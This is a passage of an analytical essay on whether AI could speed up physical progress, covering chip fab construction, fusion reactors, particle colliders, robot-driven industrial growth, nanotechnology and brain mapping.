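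Exyte, a construction company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, told Semiconductor Digest that, including design and permits, an American fab takes 38 months to reach its first wafers, while a very large one in Taiwan took about 20. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock building in the US. Exyte also credits Taiwanese builders' experience, which lets them work from drawings with half the usual detail.

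If the ramp-up takes 18 months in either country, an American company that built a fab at the Taiwanese pace would reach full output in 38 months instead of 56. That is about 1.5 times as fast, without any new technology. AI might help by preparing permit applications or by testing a digital copy of the fab for faults before construction.

A large fab now costs more than $20 billion. The building accounts for $4–6 billion, and most of the rest goes on machines. The most expensive machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and Quartz (2026) puts the newest model at about $380 million. A finished building can therefore stand for a long time without producing chips. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but it doesn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

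Tuning is slow because a wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. If engineers change an early step, they may not learn its full effect until the chips are finished, so they can complete only about four rounds a year. They can test many settings at once and inspect wafers along the way. AI could make better use of those inspections and reduce the number of rounds needed, but it could not make each round much shorter.

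### When the chips are for AI

Delays in building fabs also slow AI, which needs chips to run and to test new ideas. At a news conference in June 2026, Wei said that demand had outstripped supply and that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

The world's stock of AI chips has nevertheless been doubling about every seven months. It can grow faster than the number of fabs because chip designs improve and AI takes over capacity that used to serve other products. TSMC is also converting older production lines. But the capacity left to take over is limited. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, already brought in 61 per cent of TSMC's revenue in early 2026. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, giving these chips all of TSMC's capacity would raise their output to only about 1.6 times its current level, less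 than one doubling.

After that, growth would depend mainly on better designs and new fabs. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by a little over 30 per cent in 2026. At that rate, revenue would double in about two years and eight months, though it also reflects prices, so output may be growing more slowly. The supply of chips in 2029 therefore depends largely on factories that companies are starting now. TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined.

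The company can sometimes work at the fast end of its own timetable. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, reports that TSMC will build another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and start production there in the first half of 2028. This fab was not among the three new fabs TSMC listed in April 2026, so the time from announcement to production should be little more than two years at most. But TSMC already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan and may have begun preparing before the announcement.

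### Two fusion machines

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The leading reactor design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine hydrogen at more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the hydrogen is a plasma, a gas of charged particles.

The largest public project is ITER, which seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building in southern France. ITER (2024) plans to begin research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant, in 2039. It aims to produce ten times as much fusion power as its heaters put into the plasma. An earlier plan was to make a first plasma in 2016, but that date slipped to 2019, 2020 and then 2025, according to Physics World.

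ITER's managers then abandoned the 2025 target because meeting it would have meant running the machine with known defects, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The new plan starts with a more complete machine, so deuterium–tritium operation has slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. ITER now says that all the superconducting magnets are finished and that the project is on schedule.

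Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to produce more fusion power than the heaters put into the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. The company once hoped to have it running in 2025, but OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* gives 2027 as the target for first plasma. Fusion Energy Base reports that the machine is roughly 80 per cent built. A power plant called ARC would follow in Virginia, and the company wants it to supply 400 megawatts from the early 2030s, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026).

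SPARC can be smaller than ITER because it has stronger magnets. Other things being equal, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is about 12 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 for ITER, so each cubic metre could in principle produce more than 25 times as much power. The superconductor that makes this possible was not sold in large enough quantities when engineers designed ITER. AI might therefore save more time by finding a better magnet material than by improving the construction plan for a huge machine.

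### What a simulator can and cannot show

AI has already improved the control of plasmas. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator, then used it on a tokamak in Lausanne. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024, a team led from Princeton used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds in advance and steer away from it. Google DeepMind has also worked with Commonwealth on simulations of SPARC that should let its operators rule out many poor settings before the first experiment.

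But these tokamaks got most of their heat from outside the plasma, while the plasma in a power plant has to heat itself. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fifth of the energy goes to helium nuclei that stay in the plasma and warm it. If ITER reaches its target, the helium will supply twice as much heat as the external heaters. No tokamak has run in this state, so a simulator can only extrapolate to it.

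The other four fifths of the energy goes to neutrons, which fly out and damage the walls. SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds, too short to show whether a wall can survive for years. A plant also has to make its own tritium by letting the neutrons strike lithium, and it has to run reliably enough to sell electricity. A stronger neutron source could age wall samples faster, but it would have to be built first.

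If designers have to learn from each machine how to build the next, these delays add up. Suppose fusion needs three generations of machine, each taking six years to build and two to test. The programme would take 24 years. Halving the construction time would cut it to 15, making the programme 1.6 times as fast. If better simulation also made one generation unnecessary, it would take ten years, making it 2.4 times as fast. Commonwealth is trying to overlap the generations instead, by putting its latest funding into ARC before SPARC has run. This saves time if SPARC works as expected, but a surprise could force the company to redesign ARC.

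Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 per cent of what slows progress in commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, that limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Duraisamy suspects that some of the same bottlenecks apply to fusion, but says the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold. Stronger magnets are one example, because they reduce the amount of construction needed.

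### Do particle physicists lack data or ideas?

The history of the Higgs boson supports Amodei's claim that particle physicists need a bigger accelerator more than greater intelligence. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, but experimenters did not find it until 2012, after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

CERN's preferred successor to the Large Hadron Collider is the FCC-ee, a 91-kilometre ring that would collide electrons with positrons. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion. CERN plans to decide by the end of 2028 whether to go ahead. Construction would start in the early 2030s, and the first data would arrive in about 2045.

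More intelligence may not bring that date forward. A feasibility study found no technical barriers, but CERN still has to find several billion francs. It has also tied the timetable to the LHC, which will run until 2041 after an upgrade. Digging the tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the cost, so cheaper tunnelling would help, but even a free tunnel would leave about 10 billion francs to pay.

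AI can also get more out of the data that physicists already expect to have. One aim of the upgraded LHC is to measure how often collisions produce two Higgs bosons at once, which would show how the Higgs interacts with itself. In 2019, the teams running the two largest LHC experiments expected a combined signal about four standard deviations above the background. By 2025 they expected more than seven from the same number of collisions, largely because machine learning had become better at recognising the particles involved. The strength of a signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so this improvement is equivalent to about tripling the data.

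Old data can still yield new results, but physicists may need new data to check them. In 2022, a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, published a very precise measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, using collisions recorded by 2011. The result disagreed sharply with the standard theory. Two years later, an equally precise measurement at the LHC agreed with the theory. Physicists also cannot reanalyze the great majority of past LHC collisions, because the detectors have to discard the data within a fraction of a second.

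Researchers can use some cheaper instruments to look for signs of particles too heavy for the LHC to produce. In 2023, physicists in Colorado used trapped molecules in an ordinary laboratory to test whether the electron's charge is perfectly round. They found no distortion, which counts against many theories that predict heavy new particles. A distortion would have shown that something new exists, but not which particle was responsible.

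Other researchers are trying to shrink the accelerator. In 2019, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a laser and a plasma to accelerate electrons to 7.8 billion electronvolts in 20 centimetres. A conventional machine would need hundreds of metres to reach that energy. The FCC-ee needs beams with up to about 23 times that energy and far more particles, so a plasma collider is still a distant prospect.

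Amodei is therefore right that reasoning alone cannot choose between theories whose predictions differ only at energies nobody has reached. But he understates what intelligence could do with existing colliders and small experiments, both of which would produce results well before 2045.

### How far builders can hurry

Governments have built very large plants quickly when they cared little about the cost. The United States began building the B Reactor at Hanford, the first full-scale plutonium reactor, in 1943 and had it running by September 1944. The government spent about $390 million on the whole site, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. It employed as many as 45,000 construction workers and gave some residents only 30 days to leave. Estimates of the cleanup cost now run to hundreds of billions of dollars, though much of the waste comes from later decades.

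Even this project could not skip the first test at full scale. Within hours of reaching significant power, the reactor began to shut itself down, because the nuclear reactions were producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. DuPont engineers had added about 500 spare fuel channels as a precaution, and the operators solved the problem by filling them. Without those channels, the rushed project might have needed a long rebuild.

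Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long tuning a factory can take. Ford started building the plant in spring 1941 and completed its first bomber there in autumn 1942, but did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

The AI company xAI built a data centre much faster. In 2024, by its own account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. At about $30,000 each, the first 100,000 would have cost $3 billion. The company moved into an empty factory and ran gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. The turbines drew complaints about pollution and missing permits. Other companies had already made the chips and turbines. A rich customer can save time by buying such equipment before its rivals do, but not all customers can do this at once.

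A rush to build fabs would face the same problem. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build, about as much as 6,000 people do in three years. A company could hire twice as many people, and robots might eventually do much of the work. But the extra labour would save little time if the chipmaking machines arrived late. ASML sold only 44 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2024, up from about 40 in 2021, despite years of promises to increase production.

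## Robots that build robots: when physical work stops being scarce

Chip factories, fusion machines and drug trials all need people to carry, assemble, measure and repair things. Robots that could do this as well as people would help every field that is short of workers. They could clear a jammed rack in a laboratory at night, or supply much of the labour for building a large chip factory. They could also make more robots, so the supply of physical work could grow without waiting for people to be born and trained. Steps that must happen in sequence would still take time, but researchers could run many more experiments side by side and would probably get their machines sooner.

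Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. They describe their paper, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), as a rough research note.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages, beginning with AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI systems would advise them as they work, improve how whole factories run and coordinate large projects. Better guidance might double each worker's output, better organisation might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold gain in physical output, which they round to about ten.

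The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high. It comes from comparing average firms with those near the top. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites US statistics showing that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes roughly a third of that gap to management and other things AI could improve, which implies a gain of about a sixth. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials, and the tenfold figure depends on having them.

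The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network could reproduce all of its own equipment, though no single robot would copy itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of molecules build things. Its feasibility is disputed. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller machines would reproduce faster, as smaller organisms do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they treat days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast machines complex enough to rebuild an industrial economy could double.

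They expect this growth to start later than rapid growth in AI capability, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them are expensive to collect, and the real world interferes in ways a computer does not. They also expect it to be slower at first. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to become twice as efficient. A company that trains a better AI system can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

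### How long robots might take to double

The speed of an industrial explosion depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines takes to build another stock of the same size. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

One estimate compares what factories contain with what they make:

Doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings ÷ value they add in a year

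In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. (The note prints both figures in billions, but US manufacturing is about a thousand times that size.) The calculation ignores the cost of labour and the time it takes to build a factory. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than offset the labour cost, and that skilled AI control could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of roughly a year or less.

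The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

A five-month doubling time is too optimistic, because a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of a factory. If a manufacturer normally spreads that cost over ten years, but robots have to double in one, the price of each year's robots must cover ten times as much of it. With a two-year doubling time, the price must cover only five times as much, and by then each robot has done work worth $480,000. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These corrections raise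 the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from robot production might then halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. They also give different figures for it, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, which better supports the slower figure.

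Growth could then accelerate, because goods usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings and the initial doubling time is a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, whereas at a constant rate it would take nine. Growth might not accelerate this way if even one essential kind of equipment stayed expensive.

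### What an input-output table adds

The manufacturing estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes every industry. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can operate robots, but that nobody invents any further technology.

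He uses an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

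The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. For every industry, the following must balance:

Yearly output = materials other industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

In an imaginary economy with one product, 100 tonnes of equipment make 100 tonnes of output a year. If 30 tonnes of that output are used as materials and 10 replace worn-out equipment, 60 remain to expand the stock. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.6). In a real economy, the maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which some mix of industries can make enough of every product for materials, replacements and expansion. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy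 does.

Binder's calculation covers 402 US industries and uses 2017 data, the latest available at this level of detail. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes and there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories.

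The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not. Robots may therefore matter more than AI scientists to overall economic growth.

Binder's essay says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. The more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests a larger effect. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but with factories working their present hours, a tenfold rise in both costs would lengthen the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two.

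### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

In Part 3, Binder estimates that redesigned production could double every four to eight months without new inventions. Factories without people would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, or return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment.

At such speeds, construction delays become a severe limit. A simplified version of his model has one product and a fixed delay before new equipment starts working:

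Growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If new equipment came into use immediately, an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year would double in about ten months. If all its equipment took two years to come into use, it would double in 22 months. Making the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time from ten months to five without the delay, but only from 22 months to about 15 with it. An industry such as chipmaking, where a new factory takes years to reach full output, would therefore gain much less from better robots than one that could build a simple assembly plant in six months. Binder's fastest estimates assume that permits take no time and that builders match the quickest construction on record.

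### The slow start

The US economy could not begin doubling every year as soon as capable AI arrived, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition across 71 broad industries while keeping consumption at today's level. In the model, machinery and basic metals double within months because their current output is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because power stations require a lot of equipment and because utilities are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare investment to redirect towards them relative to their size.

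If factories kept their present hours, utilities would take 4.3 years to double. Running every plant around the clock would cut this to 2.4 years, but construction delays and a realistic level of saving would raise it to four or five years. The next doubling would take about half as long. Demolishing shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

These figures come from a model that assumes a planner always makes the best investment for growth and automated production works well from the start. Real investors would probably wait for proof that the robots worked, and early projects would go wrong. But companies may have already built many robots and power stations before AI reaches this level. Binder acknowledges both points but does not model them. For a laboratory waiting for a new accelerator, the slow start might matter more than the eventual yearly doubling.

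### Robots at the end of 2026

Binder expects AI that can do every remote job to be able to control a robot too, because those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now use them to perform surgery, which suggests that the hardware can already do skilled work and lacks only a capable AI controller.

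Manufacturers already had 5 million simpler industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). At that rate the stock doubles in about eight years. Traditionally, engineers had to program every movement in advance, so these robots suit repetitive jobs much better than repairs or building work.

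Humanoid robot shipments are rising, though counts differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide total at just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from shops, theme parks and public venues.

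Few of these robots do the work an industrial explosion would need. IDC (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of those deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. According to Counterpoint Research, manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehouses and logistics for 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in total.

Tesla's Optimus shows what is holding robots back. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes a report that the robots' hands broke, suppliers could not keep up and the AI could not handle unfamiliar tasks. A month later, Tesla was aiming to deliver its first robots to customers in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

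Binder replies that robots can do a lot without humanlike hands. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a simple two-part hook, and engineers could fix tools directly to a robot's arm. This is a good answer to robots' lack of dexterity, but a weaker one to their lack of durability. A $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour has to work 1,000 hours to pay for itself. If its hands wear out after 200 hours, the owner will have replaced them four times by then.

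Shipment figures also do not show how often robots need help, which largely determines how much labour they save. Suppose a robot performs an action every ten seconds and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. It fails between three and four times an hour. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, one person can look after only about three robots. At 99.9 per cent, one person could look after about 33. Robots that look nearly perfect in a demonstration may therefore still need a large human staff, and the last improvement in reliability may save more labour than all the earlier ones.

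### Gears, minerals and chips

Even with perfect control software, the supply of parts would limit robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that the first humanoid parts to run short would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the paper's reference robot needs six. If the entire supply went into humanoids, it would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 total. More dexterous hands might triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

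Manufacturers could make more reducers, which need neither a cleanroom nor the precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although Western companies could convert car plants faster. These estimates assume that people manage the work and robots do not yet help build robots.

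Minerals look like a smaller obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's analysis, so poorer ores would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also chose to stop burning coal and gas, he expects that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Chips are harder to assess. A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chip production is plausibly the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment required, and that makers could make up for slow factory construction by starting more factories. He conceded that he had not looked into this in detail and that his model might obscure the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry.

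Binder's answer depends heavily on how much computing a robot's mind needs. His central estimate is that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, in which case one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. But the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were 100 times higher, a server would replace little more than one worker and cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre, which is almost five years of that worker's pay. Chipmakers would then have to expand enormously before robots could take over most physical work. If computing costs fall as quickly as Binder expects, this would delay the robots but not stop them permanently.

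### The tasks that people keep

Some physical tasks may remain hard to automate for years. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because workers could move from automated jobs to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

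The calculation assumes that everyone can do the remaining work. If only a fifth of workers could learn it, production could grow only fourfold. The calculation also leaves out the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence, such as commissioning a chip factory.

Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti give such "weak links" more importance in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) and argue that they would limit a growth explosion. In their account, automation has helped the US economy mainly by replacing people, who improve slowly, with machines, which improve quickly. Tasks that people still do miss out on that faster improvement. Their argument is compatible with Binder's 20-fold growth for a few years, because the economy can grow a lot before weak links limit it. Binder and the two economists disagree about whether the last tasks will be automated before the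 economy reaches that limit.

### Waymo and permission to operate

Regulators could also keep capable robots out of some places. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but could hardly stop it, because any state or country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious. It reviews nine arguments against explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but leaves open how strongly governments would respond and how far physical bottlenecks would limit production.

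Driverless cars, which have a longer safety record than any humanoid robot, show that a machine can perform well on average and still be far from unrestricted use. Waymo, the leading American operator, has published analyses finding that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. It has still had to recall its software more than once, including in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while the truck was being towed backwards. Its former rival Cruise also reported fewer crashes than human drivers. But in October 2023, one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then paused driverless rides nationwide.

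Regulators can have reason to stop a company's cars even when their average record is good. An average over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it would barely change if the cars handled every rare emergency badly. The cars also share software, so a mistake one makes in an unusual situation may be a mistake they all make, as it was with the towed truck. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even that distance is too short to compare death rates precisely.

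Robot factories should need less of this kind of permission than cars do. A company can keep people out of a factory, as manufacturers have long done around industrial robot arms, and a failure there usually wastes time and materials rather than killing people. Building sites, roads and power lines are harder to close off, and an automated economy would need them to expand its electricity supply. Regulation may therefore slow the construction of power stations more than the assembly of robots, which would lengthen the part of the build-out that Binder already expects to be slowest.

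## Nanotechnology and brain emulation: technologies that need tools nobody has built

Researchers would have to invent some of the instruments they need before they could test nanotechnology, the last stage of growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The same is true of whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Robot factories, by contrast, would mostly use machines that engineers already know how to build.

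### Factories that place molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing would use tiny machines to position reactive molecules so that each one bonds where the designer intended. The machines would repeat this step to build objects in which every atom has a planned position. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

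Living cells already do something similar when ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time, in the order a gene specifies. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters, Drexler describes a desktop factory that would do this with machinery. Computers would control conveyors and positioning arms, with the smallest arms joining molecules and larger ones fitting the results together. Such a factory would be very productive for its weight, because a part a million times smaller has a millionth as far to move and can repeat its movement a million times as often.

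Drexler calculates that one device could carry out about a million reactions a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a device that added one atom at a time would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. Building it in an hour would take about 14 trillion devices. The first devices would therefore have to help make more, and 44 doublings would turn one device into more than 14 trillion.

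### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that such machines were impossible. He reasoned that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction and would stick to whatever they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the whole molecule and bring its reactive part to the target.

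Smalley then argued that a machine without fingers would need something like an enzyme, and that enzymes work only in water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal, so a factory based on enzymes could not make a computer chip. Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that positioning the molecules would give more control over where they react. In his last letter, Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction, and he expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

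The claim about water was too strong, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. The last objection is stronger, because neither man could settle it by argument. Experiments are needed to find out how many reactions a machine can carry out reliably.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review for the US Congress, found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Engineers might readily build the structures he described, but "only by using tools that do not yet exist". The report could not predict how fast or accurate the factories he proposed would become, or which research path would lead to them, and it recommended funding experiments. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's analysis of space travel by rocket, published in 1903,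 54 years before the first satellite.

The review also explains that engineers cannot just mix the parts and let them assemble themselves, because simple self-assembly does not correct errors, so mistakes accumulate. If each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up in the right place, 37 per cent of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with 10,000 parts will be.

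### What laboratories have built since

Researchers have since learned to build precise shapes from DNA. In 2006, Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of viral DNA into stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across, using some 200 short strands to hold the folds in place. In 2018, a team in Munich attached a 25-nanometre DNA arm to a platform and steered it with electric fields. But DNA bends and jitters, so such an arm can position its load only to within a few nanometres. Controlling which chemical bonds form requires precision of about a tenth of a nanometre.

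Proteins can hold atoms more exactly. Biologists can now compute a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a shape they want. David Baker's laboratory has designed hollow protein cages and axles that fit inside rings. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on one of the laboratory's designed particles, but a protein machine that builds other things to order is still a long way off.

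Scanning probe microscopes come closest to the mechanical chemistry that Drexler described. They scan a surface with a needle that can end in a single atom. In 2012, an Australian team used one to make a transistor whose working part is a single phosphorus atom. In 2017, a team in Alberta picked up a hydrogen atom with the needle and pressed it onto a chosen silicon atom to repair a mistake. This is a positioned reaction of the kind Smalley doubted, but it is one reaction on one kind of surface, and the needle moves only one atom at a time.

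### Why each tool has to wait for the last

None of these devices has built a more capable device, and Drexler's plan depends on that step. In his 2003 letters, he proposes using self-assembly, and perhaps scanning probes, to make simple molecular machines that work in liquid. These machines would give chemists limited control over where molecules react. Chemists would then use them to build machines that offer better control, and repeat the process until they had a factory.

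AI could do much of the design for every stage in advance, and simulate whether a part would hold together and whether two molecules would react as intended. But as the National Research Council pointed out, showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The same is true of the crystals on GNoME's list. Someone still has to make each tool, measure where its atoms ended up and find out why it fails.

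Even a superhuman designer would have to build these tools in sequence, because each generation is needed to make the next. If there are six generations, and each takes six months to design and 18 months to build and debug, the whole programme takes 12 years. Instant design would cut that to nine. A thousand laboratories could try rival designs for the third generation, but none could build the fourth until one of those designs worked.

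AI might shorten the chain by skipping generations. Forethought's note allows for this, suggesting that AI might quickly develop advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first. If better design eliminated three of the six generations and took no time itself, the programme would last four and a half years.

Proteins offer the most plausible shortcut, because the ribosome is already a programmable machine that builds them atom for atom. A designer can order the DNA for a new protein and have bacteria make it within weeks, so the first generation of nanomachines needs no new tools. Later generations may be easier to simulate than biology, because two small molecules meeting in a vacuum, each held in a known position, are far simpler than a drug in a living cell.

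The hard step is moving from soft proteins in water to stiff machines that can build things like diamond. Even with a simulator, researchers would still have to make the first stiff tool with something softer, and the simulation would not reveal a defect that the simulator's makers did not know about. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler argues that automated research will make hard goals easier to reach, and that some advances provide the tools for others. He is writing about AI development, where a team can test hundreds of variants by running code, while a nanotechnologist would have to build each variant.

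### Making a map of a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most recent major review of the field, defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is not an emulation, even if it imitates the writer well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

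To emulate a brain, researchers have to image its tissue, trace its wiring, measure how its neurons behave and run the resulting model. They image a dead brain by preserving it, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. AI then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

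The first map of an insect's whole brain, a fruit-fly larva's, took 12 years, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues then mapped the brain of an adult female fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). The largest complete map so far is of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain describe in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) as the result of a decade's work.

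| Map | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | 12 years |
| Adult female fly, brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 6 years after the images came out |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | 125 million | About 10 years |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million | 9 years from the start of the programme |

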